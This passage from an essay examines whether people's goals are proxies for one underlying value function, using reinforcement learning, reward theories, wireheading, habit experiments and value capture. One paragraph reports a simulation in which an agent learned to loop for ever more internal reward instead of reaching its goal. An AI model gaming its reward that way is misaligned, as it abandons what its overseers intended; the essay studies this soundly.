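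The same argument applies to the single-function claim. If a mother's concern for her child is a proxy for something else, whether pleasure or some hidden value, her care depends on a connection between the child's welfare and that other thing, and the connection could fail. A defender might say that her evaluator gives the child's welfare an enormous value without any belief about what it leads to. That would make her as reliable as an altruist, but it would be hard to say what the child's welfare was a proxy for.

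Garson agrees with hedonists that pleasure is important, but he thinks people can want other things, such as a friend's recovery, for their own sake. On his view, an ultimate desire survives only if the person gets pleasure from satisfying it or from imagining it satisfied. A monk's desire for sex can last his whole life because he enjoys the thought, even though he never acts on it. Garson draws on the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who proposes that pleasure and pain keep an animal's goals in line with its biological needs. In one of Dickinson's experiments, rats became ill hours after drinking sugar water. They still sought it out until they tasted it again and felt sick.

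If Garson is right, pleasure selects people's goals much as an editor selects articles for a magazine, and the goals needn't be about pleasure any more than the articles need be about the editor. Ana kept her step-count goal only while she believed it served her health, but wanting the friend to recover doesn't depend on believing that the recovery serves another goal. Pleasure could therefore regulate every ultimate desire without any of them being a proxy for it.

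### The reward signal

The brain's reward signal might seem a better candidate, because it doesn't have to feel like anything. De Font-Reaulx uses "nativism" for the view that reward in people is the innate signal triggered by high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Other things acquire value by predicting that signal, as the sound did for the mouse that got cheese.

Nativism works well as an account of learning, because a signal that drives updates should be simple and stable, and innate responses to food or injury are both. It is less plausible as an account of what people want. If people were also trying to get this signal, scientific discovery and love would matter only as ways of getting more of it. A physicist would care about explaining dark matter only for the praise or food it brought her, much as in psychological hedonism.

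On the nativist view, it would also be ideal to trigger the reward signal artificially, which AI researchers call wireheading. Suppose Ana's ordinary day produces reward signals that add up to 40, and pressing a button produces a signal of 1 each time. Pressing it once a second for an hour would give her 3,600, so on this view she should keep pressing while her sister waits for her at the hospital. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard even mild versions of this, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist them on reflection.

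A nativist could say the button has no appeal because Ana has never pressed it, and her learned values reflect only signals she has already received. That might be true of her habits, but if her planning aimed at the signal, an accurate description of the button should be enough to make her want it.

*AI Alignment and Human Reward* connects this problem with Nozick's experience machine, noting that a life in the machine is highly rewarding if pleasure is reward, but not necessarily if pleasure is only a signal of reward. The signal could be present when the reward is missing.

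In an ordinary reinforcement learning program, one number both corrects the learner's estimates and defines success. De Font-Reaulx thinks nothing in people does both. Whatever corrects people's estimates should be simple enough to be innate, but they seem to pursue goals as sophisticated as truth and fairness.

### Acquired goals

Another view is that reward is the satisfaction of goals that people have come to hold for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx calls this the goal-based view and attributes it to Juechems and Summerfield, among others. If a mathematician wanted to prove the Goldbach conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a proof would be rewarding even if it led to nothing else. This view matches the way people usually explain each other's behaviour. If it is right, many stated goals aren't proxies, so a defender of the single-function claim has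 to reject it.

De Font-Reaulx makes two objections. The first is that the desire to prove a theorem and the innate appeal of calories seem to play very different roles in the mind, so it is odd to treat both as reward. The second is that the view leads to a regress. Nobody is born wanting to prove the Goldbach conjecture, so the mathematician must have acquired that goal, presumably by learning. But a learner needs a target to judge which results are better, and terminal goals were supposed to supply that target. If an earlier terminal goal supplied it, the same question arises about that goal.

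The regress stops if innate rewards guide the choice of goals. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, works through an example in which Alexander the Great could devote his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each would have him do something different in each setting. In the palace, for example, conquest means motivating the nobles and luxury means drinking. Rigoli gives the chance that each course will bring an innately rewarding experience, such as admiration:

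| | Battlefield | Palace | City square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If Alexander spent equal time in each setting, conquest would be rewarded about 73% of the time, and each of the other goals about 37%. In Rigoli's model, he therefore adopts conquest and from then on pursues it as an end in itself, even in the palace, where luxury would bring more reward.

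Rigoli's model shows a gap in the regress argument. A learner needs some standard for keeping one goal and dropping another, but needn't be aiming at that standard. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but a hungry fox is only looking for a rabbit. Innate rewards could select Alexander's goal of conquest in the same way without being what he wants. Whether conquest remains a proxy depends on whether he would give it up if it no longer brought admiration.

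### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own theory, evidentialism about reward, separates two roles that a single number has in a standard program. On this theory, the reward signal corrects people's estimates of basic value, which is what they try to obtain. A pleasant taste, for example, is evidence that food has basic value, not the value itself.

He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, from which the brain estimates the tree's distance. The estimate is about the tree, although the brain has only the signal to go on. Similarly, food produces a reward signal, from which the mind estimates the food's value. He therefore treats artificial reward as a kind of optical illusion. A rational person who believed this theory would have no reason to press the button, because it would produce the signal without the value that the signal normally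 indicates.

In online comments under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the learner knows it. He adds that anyone unsure of the signal's accuracy has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. If Ana might later find that she values city life less than she thinks, she should hesitate to sell the family farm, since she can still sell it next year.

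The mathematics needs only a small change to the mouse's learning rule. Let u(s, a, s′) be the basic value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. It depends on a hidden parameter, θ, which the learner never sees. The learner receives a signal, o, and uses it where the mouse used the reward:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [o + V(s′) − old V(s)].

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far one signal can move the estimate. In the mouse's rule α was 1, but a learner with an unreliable signal has to average over many experiences, so it needs a smaller α.

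De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which the estimates settle on the correct values, which is that the signal must be right on average for each step:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u(s, a, s′).

Individual signals can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. The result also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation, returns to each one often enough and makes gradually smaller corrections.

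Suppose a swim has a basic value of 6 for Ana and leads to nothing else. Her first four swims produce signals of 4, 8, 5 and 7, because the water is sometimes cold. If she averages all the signals so far after each swim, her estimate goes from 4 to 6, then to about 5.7 and back to 6, which is the correct value even though none of the four signals was 6.

Suppose healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar, which is de Font-Reaulx's example of failure. If a doughnut is worth 2 to Ana but produces signals that average 9, her estimate will approach 9, and eating more doughnuts will only entrench the mistake. A more sophisticated learner that weighed hypotheses by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could make the same mistake. Both "sweet things are valuable" and "healthy things are valuable" predict that a ripe peach will taste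 good, but the doughnut's taste would count as evidence for the first, which is false.

Reflection can sometimes correct the estimate. De Font-Reaulx imagines wanting a doughnut, reading that it has 600 calories and wanting it less, without having tasted anything new. But the label helps only someone who already cares about health, and that concern must come from other signals or be innate. If most of her signals were biased in the same direction, she would have nothing to correct them with.

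The comparison with distance is weakest here. Someone who doubts her eyes can walk to the tree or use a tape measure, but she can check a signal or belief about basic value only against other signals and beliefs about it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a related difficulty mathematically. If the reward depends on features of the world that the learner can't perceive, the problem is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. People might still be able to learn what has basic value, but only if their signals carry enough information about it.

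### How a goal inherits value

Evidentialism concerns the source of people's estimates. To explain how value spreads from one outcome to another, de Font-Reaulx uses the formula that gave Ana's walk a value of 10 before her injury and −10 after it. His own example is Miriam's flu shot, to which he doesn't attach numbers. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.20 to 0.05. The vaccine then inherits

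[−100 − 0] × [0.05 − 0.20] = 15.

If the sore arm is worth −2 in itself, getting vaccinated is worth 15 − 2 = 13.

This differs from the usual calculation in reinforcement learning, which gives the total value of a situation, including whatever would have happened anyway. After the shot, Miriam has a 5% chance of flu and a sore arm, so her total is −5 − 2 = −7. A neighbour who was already partly immune, and whose risk is 5% with or without the shot, would also have a total of −7 after getting it. But on de Font-Reaulx's formula the shot is worth −2 to him, because all it does is give him a sore arm, so he has no reason to get it.

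The formula should count only what the vaccine causes. If people who get vaccinated also tend to wash their hands more, they will catch flu less often partly because of the handwashing. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what would follow if someone intervened to bring about the outcome without changing its usual causes.

Miriam can change her mind about the vaccine for two different reasons. If she learns that the vaccine would cut her risk only to 0.15, it inherits 5 and is worth 3 overall. If she instead has a mild case of flu and decides that flu is worth only −60, the vaccine inherits 9 and is worth 7. In the first case, she revises a belief about a means. According to evidentialism, she also revises an estimate in the second case, namely her estimate of how much basic value is at stake.

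Miriam's choice of the clinic wouldn't by itself show which of these numbers had led to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds the same ambiguity when a person chooses between two cars based partly on how well each will age.

An observer who knows some of a person's values can infer others from them. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man or seen him near a scorpion. He infers this from what nearly everyone wants, such as not being hurt. Such predictions are good evidence that many values depend on others. But they would work just as well if the cousin valued his health, his friends and his freedom separately, so they don't show that all values depend on one.

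### Whether basic value is more than a label

De Font-Reaulx defines "basic value" by its role in motivation, so one could suspect that it is only a name for whatever motivates people. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximize holiness. Kurt's pursuit of holiness can explain everything he does, even if nothing in the world is holy.

Kurt's case makes it harder to say what would count as misleading evidence. If nothing is holy, there is no true amount of holiness for his estimates to approach, and the convergence result doesn't apply to him. If basic value is instead whatever moves a person, a doughnut that Ana finds irresistible has a lot of it, and the sugar hasn't misled her. Sugar misleads her only if some fact makes her estimate wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether there is such a fact.

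Carruthers describes two theories of pleasure that differ on a similar question. In evaluativism, good and bad feelings represent how good or bad something is, so they can be accurate or inaccurate. In imperativism, a feeling is more like a command, such as "Eat this!", which can be a bad order but can't be false. If reward signals worked like commands, evidentialists would be wrong to treat them as evidence of anything.

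A biologist might suggest that the missing fact is whether something helps an animal survive and reproduce. That would provide a definite standard for judging whether reward signals are accurate. It would also imply that a couple happy with their decision not to have children had made a mistake about their own values, which few people would accept.

Garson's theory faces much the same objection, since a hedonist could use "pleasure" to mean whatever strengthens desires. He grants that the objection has some merit, but says it would count against his theory if one brain process turned out to cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, with neither affecting the other. Pleasure then wouldn't be what keeps desires going.

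Evidentialism also makes testable predictions. People should discount a reward once they learn that it was faked, and they should revise their wants when they get relevant information, even without a new reward. A creature that only chased its reward signal would do neither, but a person with several ultimate desires might do both. If Ana wants both sweet food and good health, reading "600 calories" will make a doughnut less appealing to her, even if no single quantity underlies the two desires. Confirming the predictions could therefore support separating reward from value, but it wouldn't show that reward is evidence of only one kind of value.

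### Discovering values and changing them

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also wrote *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, reached a similar view of reward in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They start from the way people say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they pursued a goal for years before realizing it was only what others expected of them. They take this as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and update them, rather than just having urges that come and go.

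Facts about the world don't by themselves tell anyone what to care about, so evidence about values needs another source. Wentworth and Lorell propose that rewards are that evidence. In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time and likes them, so he raises his estimate of their value. He then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he learns that they are healthy, he raises it again, this time by inference from his existing belief that health is valuable. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at eating any insect, so his disgust is weak evidence about escamoles in particular, and he raises his estimate part of the way back.

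This last step is what statisticians call explaining away, in which learning of one cause makes another less likely. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that escamoles are good or bad by his own values. If he thinks he would feel disgust 80% of the time at bad food and 20% of the time at good food, his disgust raises the probability that they are bad to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

If he knows that insects disgust him almost regardless, say 95% of the time when they are bad and 90% when they are good, the figure is only

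0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

The disgust is just as strong in both cases, but in the second it is hardly evidence at all.

The obvious objection is that people's values often change, and that the new values weren't there earlier to be discovered. A man who loved nightclubs at twenty and prefers gardening at fifty needn't have preferred gardening all along. Even when someone is disappointed by something she tries, she may have learned only what it is like. A traveller who expected Venice to be quiet and found it crowded has learned about Venice, but she likes quiet places as much as before.

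The way people talk about their "true values" can't show whether such values exist. Wentworth and Lorell themselves point out that someone can have beliefs about things that don't exist, such as the whereabouts of a dog he doesn't own. People might likewise be mistaken when they reason about their true values as if these were facts to be found.

Earlier evidence can sometimes help to show whether a person misjudged what she wanted or came to want something different. Suppose a lawyer leaves her job at thirty-five and says she never really wanted it. If she was bored in every internship and felt relieved whenever a case was cancelled, she had overlooked signs that she didn't want the job. If she loved the work for ten years and lost interest after her daughter was born, it is more natural to say that she changed.

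Another test is whether the order of people's experiences matters. If two people have the same fixed values and learn about them from the same accurate evidence, they should end up with similar estimates of those values, whichever experiences come first. If early experiences instead shape what people care about, the order should have lasting effects. An experimenter could try this with unfamiliar foods or kinds of music, though not with careers. But a lasting difference might only mean that people stopped paying attention to new evidence once they had formed a view.

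The idea that people discover what they value matters more to evidentialism than to the single-function claim. A person could have one value function that changed over the years, and all her goals at each age could be proxies for the function as it was then. But de Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes and that only people's estimates of it do. He could say that the lawyer always had a value function that would rank her daughter above her career once she had a daughter. Someone could describe any change of heart this way, though, including one that a cult had spent years bringing about.

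## Whether a goal can stop being a proxy

Ana lost interest in her step count within days of learning that it no longer served her health. If every goal is a proxy, people should lose interest in any goal once it stops serving what it stands for. Psychologists have tested a simple version of this prediction for more than forty years, starting with rats that pressed levers for food.

### Making the outcome worthless

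The usual test is outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter puts the rat off the food, for instance by making it ill after a meal. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If the food still came, the rat could learn to press less just from tasting it. Because no food comes, the rat will press less only if it combines its knowledge that pressing brings this food with its knowledge that it no longer wants this food.

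In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave rats two kinds of food, one that the rats earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived whatever they did. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference, which means the rats had been pressing to get that particular food.

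Adams reported in 1982 that rats rewarded with food for 100 lever presses pressed less after he spoiled the food, whereas rats rewarded for 500 presses kept pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing whatever the food is now worth to the rat.

Habits show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but not that a goal can. A rat can press a lever out of habit without wanting to. Ana might absent-mindedly set off round the block a week after her injury, then turn back in annoyance because she no longer cares about the count. Someone who still cares about a goal will find new ways to achieve it. Suppose Tom, with his 900-day streak, gets stuck at a railway station and paces the platform until midnight to save it. No familiar cue triggered this. He worked out a new way to save the streak, so it is still his goal.

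An animal may also keep pursuing a goal because it hasn't yet found out that the outcome is worth less. The rats in Garson's example, which sought out sugar water until they tasted it again and felt sick, come from a series of experiments by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Balleine found the same pattern with hunger. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed just as much after a full meal, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. Their pressing depended on a stored value for the food, which changed only when they ate it while full.

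Some wants don't work like this. Salt-deprived rats seek salt before they have ever tasted it while deprived, and Ana needed only to hear her physiotherapist's advice. But the delay makes the proxy claim harder to test, because a goal's persistence counts against the claim only once the animal or person has had a fair chance to discover that the goal no longer serves the underlying value.

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that extensively trained participants kept responding for an outcome that had lost its value. But De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed in all five attempts to induce habits, and other groups couldn't replicate Tricomi's finding either.

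Newer methods have had some success at inducing habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people played a game on their phones in everyday life, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely than others to stay sensitive to it, although they had received more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30% in another.

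Ana's case differs slightly from all of these because she still valued her health as much as ever, but the link between walking and health had changed. The matching experiment is called contingency degradation, in which the reward stays valuable but responding now prevents it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used this method and did not find the habits they were looking for.

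When people respond for something they no longer want, the cue often seems to trigger the response. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues in which participants made plans to avoid such slips. Plans about the cue ("if I see this picture, I will press that key") worked better than plans about the outcome ("I will not press for this"). In another study, if-then plans overcame a response that people had practised in the laboratory for five days, but didn't stop people smoking. Smoking may be a stronger habit, or the smokers may still have wanted to smoke.

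The difficulty of inducing habits suggests that people are good at keeping track of what their actions are for. This gives the proxy claim some support, but hardly anyone doubts that pressing a key for a snack is a means to the snack. The claim is contentious about health, careers and friends, and experimenters can't temporarily make someone's health worthless to her to see whether she still pursues it.

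### Motives that outlive their origin

In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a goal can become independent of the motive that produced it. He called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a former sailor who may have first gone to sea only to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever. If going to sea were still a proxy for food and lodging, he should have stopped longing for it when he found an easier way to get them.

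Someone who believes in a single value function will say that years of sailing gave the man friends, skills and a picture of himself, and that he now misses these new rewards. This may well be true but, as with Tom's streak, testing it requires someone to say in advance which reward he is after. If his wife thinks it is companionship, she could arrange a weekly dinner with his old shipmates. If she is right, his longing should fade as he gets the same companionship on land. If he enjoys the dinners but still spends his Sundays staring at the harbour, she could test whether he misses using his skills by finding him some difficult work with ropes and engines. Each substitute that fails makes it less likely that he wants the sea for the sake of something else, though no number of failures could rule that out.

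He might also be relying on an out-of-date estimate, as Ana did out of habit when her café changed its baker. Because he is now a banker on land, he has no disappointing voyages to correct it. A few trips with a bad back and a crew of strangers should mostly end his longing. If he still longed for the sea after a dozen such trips, an out-of-date estimate would be a poor explanation.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates one way a goal could persist after the rewards that produced it stop. An agent moved around a small grid that contained a green square and three obstacles. It received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square, since moving now brought only penalties. Another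 agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a second network, which predicted how the caregiver would reward each action. When the caregiver left, this agent used the predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as before.

After training with one obstacle, this agent kept learning in grids with five, and did better there than a copy whose learning Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had switched off. So it could learn new ways to reach the square from its internal reward, instead of just repeating old moves out of habit, much as Tom's streak led him to pace the platform.

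Internal rewards can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned more and more internal reward, and it reached the square less often. The internal reward had failed as a proxy for the caregiver's wishes. But the agent was now maximizing only that reward, so it had no other standard by which the loops were a mistake.

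The simulated agent still had one value function, even though its reward came from a new source. Functional autonomy therefore doesn't refute the single-function claim by itself. The sailor's longing began with his need for wages, but a goal can outlast its original motive and still be a proxy for something the person values now. Allport's cases are a problem for the claim only if nothing has replaced the original motive.

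### Goals that act as rewards

People can treat something as a reward because someone tells them it is the goal, without a caregiver training them over thousands of rounds. In McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, participants did a learning task in which abstract images they had never seen before took the place of rewards. When the images matched the current goal, they produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, may have shaped those signals.

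Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, measured how well people learn from such goals. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, it produced an abstract pattern that the screen had labelled "Goal" at the start of the trial. Participants were right 79% of the time with points, 76% with one goal pattern throughout, and 65% with goal patterns that changed on every trial. Guessing would have made them right a third of the time.

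The participants with a fixed goal pattern also came to like it. At the start, they rated it about the same as the "Nongoal" pattern, but by the end they rated it 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. The pattern began as a proxy, since it meant only that they had pressed the right key. The experiment didn't test whether any of the extra liking remained after the task.

Later experiments offer a hint. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, the limited store for what they are thinking about. With practice, they replace it with a simple rule, such as "purple is good", which they can keep in long-term memory and apply without effort. In one experiment, where the goals were coloured shapes, people learned which keys to press better when a single feature, such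 as being filled in, identified all the goals than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together.

In another experiment, people learned less well when the same image could be a goal on one trial and a nongoal on the next, even though the screen showed the current labels every time. If an image's value had come only from the latest instruction, its earlier labels would have made no difference. This suggests that what people have practised valuing doesn't immediately lose its value when they learn that the goal has changed. But the effect lasted minutes and involved goals that no one had chosen, so it is very different from a sailor's love of the sea.

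These results also make it harder to say what goals are proxies for. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great adopted conquest as a goal because it brought innate rewards such as admiration. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) instead defines reward as a signal of how well someone is doing at their current goal. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that if people also choose goals for the rewards they bring, the theory becomes circular. They think the circularity may be real and might help to explain habits, addictions and lasting interests. For example, someone who decides to complete a stamp collection finds each new stamp rewarding because of that decision, and the reward makes him keener to continue.

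A goal like his would be partly an end in itself, so it could outlast whatever first made it attractive, although boredom or lack of money might still end it. Newly adopted goals seem to produce fairly weak rewards. In the experiment with a fixed pattern, participants rated how rewarding it felt to get the pattern at 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for points.

People hold to a goal more firmly once they have begun to pursue it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but judge mainly by progress towards it once they have committed. An experiment described in Molinaro and Collins's review fits this. Participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they set off, a seemingly random disruption moved them closer to the other target. They typically carried on towards their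 original target, although switching would have been quicker.

The target still attracted people after it stopped helping them go faster. A single value function could still explain this result if it included the mental effort of making a new plan. People should then switch plans once the detour is long enough, and the length at which they switch would show how much that effort matters to them.

### A function that chooses goals

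If people can create rewards by adopting goals, they need some way to choose which goals to adopt. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent with a value function for each goal and a higher-level function for choosing among the goals. In the simplest version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and 0 otherwise. A goal's value is the total reward the agent expects from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less.

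An agent that chose the goal with the highest value would keep picking the easiest one, like a child who does the same jigsaw every day. Gershman's agent instead looks for goals that will turn out better than it currently estimates. His measure adds up the prediction errors, δ, that the agent expects along the way. Suppose a task has three steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, and nothing follows it. Write E₀ for the agent's estimate of the task's value at the start, and E₁ and E₂ for its estimates after one and two steps. If delays don't matter, the sum is

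(r₁ + E₁ − E₀) + (r₂ + E₂ − E₁) + (r₃ − E₂) = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) − E₀.

The estimates in the middle cancel, so the total is the reward the agent gets minus the reward it expected at the start.

Here are some invented numbers for a boy learning the piano:

| | True value | Estimate | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Waltz | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Concerto | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

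He can already play the nursery rhyme, and he rightly thinks the concerto is beyond him, so he picks the waltz. Once he has learned it, his estimate rises to 0.60, the expected surprise falls to zero and he moves on. The hard part is predicting which goals will be a pleasant surprise before he knows their true values.

Gershman also describes a version that adds value, weighted by α, to surprise, weighted by 1 − α. If α is 0.25, the waltz starts at (0.25 × 0.60) + (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.45, and the nursery rhyme is worth 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. Once the boy has mastered the waltz, it is worth only 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, so he goes back to the nursery rhyme until something new comes along.

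The theory fits people's preference for tasks they are getting better at and their habit of pursuing arbitrary goals very efficiently. Gershman's examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He also cites an experiment in which young children could take a pencil within easy reach on a wall or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy one when told to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when told to play a game of getting one. Gershman acknowledges that researchers have yet to test whether his measure predicts the goals people choose.

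In Gershman's model, the agent chooses every goal by one measure, but that measure doesn't evaluate how good things are, even though it resembles a single value function one level above the goals. In the simplest version every goal is worth 1, so curing a disease and visiting another pub differ only in how quickly and reliably the agent could do them. Gershman allows for more complicated rewards, but those would need to come from somewhere too. He also points out that anyone could redescribe the agent as an ordinary learner by including its internal state in the description of its situation.

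In the model, people also lose interest in goals for a different reason. The boy drops the waltz because he has mastered it, while Ana dropped her step count because it had stopped serving her health. If only expected surprise mattered, she should have lost interest months earlier, once she could reliably walk 10,000 steps, and Tom should be even more bored with his streak. A larger α would help explain why they carried on, and Gershman notes that an agent that commits to one goal at a time may persist with a bad one, as people do.

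Even if people chose a goal for surprise, that wouldn't make it a proxy for surprise. If it were one, they should accept any substitute that offered as much progress. A woman learning Portuguese to talk to her husband's grandmother won't switch to Finnish just because she would improve faster. Someone who does crosswords to pass the time might happily switch to sudoku, so the model may describe that person's goals much better than hers.

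### When a measure takes over

The goals that are hardest to reconcile with the proxy claim often begin as proxies. Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends turned down operas and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough that day. Nguyen suspects they had never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Under Nguyen's full definition, a measure that comes to dominate someone's reasoning counts as value capture only if the person's own values are rich, subtle or still forming, and a simplified version of those values takes over without being adjusted to suit them.

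His main case is a published ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some had a practical reason, since employers look at rankings too. But Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the ranking itself.

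A captured goal can be a bad proxy or a new value, depending on the kind of capture. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the measure to judge how well they are doing. A historian might still say that she wants to understand the past, but judge how well she understands it by her citation count. If she starts to ignore citations after a colleague convinces her that her most cited article is her shallowest, then citations were a bad proxy for something she valued all along.

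In wholesale capture, people's account of their values changes too. The historian would say that she wants to be widely cited, and her colleague's criticism would not move her. It would be odd to call her citation count a failed proxy, because she no longer wants what it has failed to track. There are cases in between. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit to be healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. If a reminder is enough to make them care less about the number, they still had the old value.

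Tom doesn't need a reminder, since his physiotherapist has told him what the walks are doing to his knee. The platform shows that his streak is more than a habit. It might still be a proxy for his image of himself as a disciplined man, and his physiotherapist could test that by giving him demanding daily exercises. If he started counting days of exercises and gave up the walks, the walking streak would have been a proxy for discipline. If he did the exercises and still limped round the block, the simplest explanation would be that he had come to value the streak for itself.

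Molinaro and Collins suggest that their work on compressed rewards may help explain value capture. Ten thousand steps is an easy rule to remember and apply. Health as Nguyen describes it has no single identifying feature. It includes feeling good in his body, being able to make complicated movements and losing the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. A mind that saves effort by storing simple rules would tend to keep the step target rather than this richer idea of health. But Molinaro and Collins's experiments don't show this happening, because the participants didn't start with a richer value that a simple rule could displace.

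If a captured goal is a new value, it is harder to say what is wrong with it. Nguyen's answer draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people find out which goals suit them by living with them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale, and it filled his climbing days with exhaustion and dread. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, and he came home feeling restored. People who adopt a measure exactly as they find it don't make adjustments like this.

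His experience gives the single-function claim some support. His explicit goal was to climb harder routes, and he gave it up because it made him miserable, much as Ana gave up her step count because it was bad for her. But dread, boredom, calm and interest may not all measure the same thing, and Millgram's account doesn't depend on their doing so. The account is also less helpful when a captured goal makes someone happy. A man who is happy pursuing a Fitbit step count gets no sign that anything is wrong, and he won't find out whether he would have been happier canoeing, because paddling doesn't add to his count.

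## How well people can check a goal against what they value

Nguyen gave up chasing harder climbs because he noticed how much he dreaded them. To check a goal this way, people need some access to whatever evaluates it, and they try to get that access in several ways. Suppose a firm in another city offers Ana a job. She pictures the new office and her mood lifts a little, she predicts that she will be happier there by next spring, and she tells her sister that the salary tempts her.

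Ana can react to an option, predict how it would make her feel and explain why she chose it, and she could get any of these wrong while getting the others right. She might feel a lift because of a flattering photograph, leave the commute out of her prediction, or cite the salary as her reason when it had nothing to do with her choice.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

If people's reactions reflect one underlying value, the wording of a question shouldn't change which option they rank higher. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

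In the first experiment, 173 students imagined being offered such bets and chose the one they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who values the safe bet more should choose it and also ask more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Over six pairs, the answers divided like this:

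| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. These ratings were just as high when the prices they gave the bets contradicted their choices, so the students weren't indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. The $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, but the $16 prize needs a lot. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payout. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, the size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible wins affected only their prices.

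Careless mistakes alone can't explain the table. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in each pair, and both answers report that preference apart from occasional random slips. If p is the proportion of cases in which the student truly prefers the safe bet, the four percentages imply that

p × (1 − p) = [(0.085 × 0.459) − (0.425 × 0.031)] / [(0.085 + 0.459) − (0.425 + 0.031)] ≈ 0.29.

But p × (1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, which it reaches when p is a half, so no value of p fits the answers.

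This rules out random slips as the whole explanation, but people might still have a stable value for each bet and set prices in a way that exaggerates large prizes. Similarly, flour has a definite weight even if a kitchen scale adds 200 grams whenever the bowl is glass.

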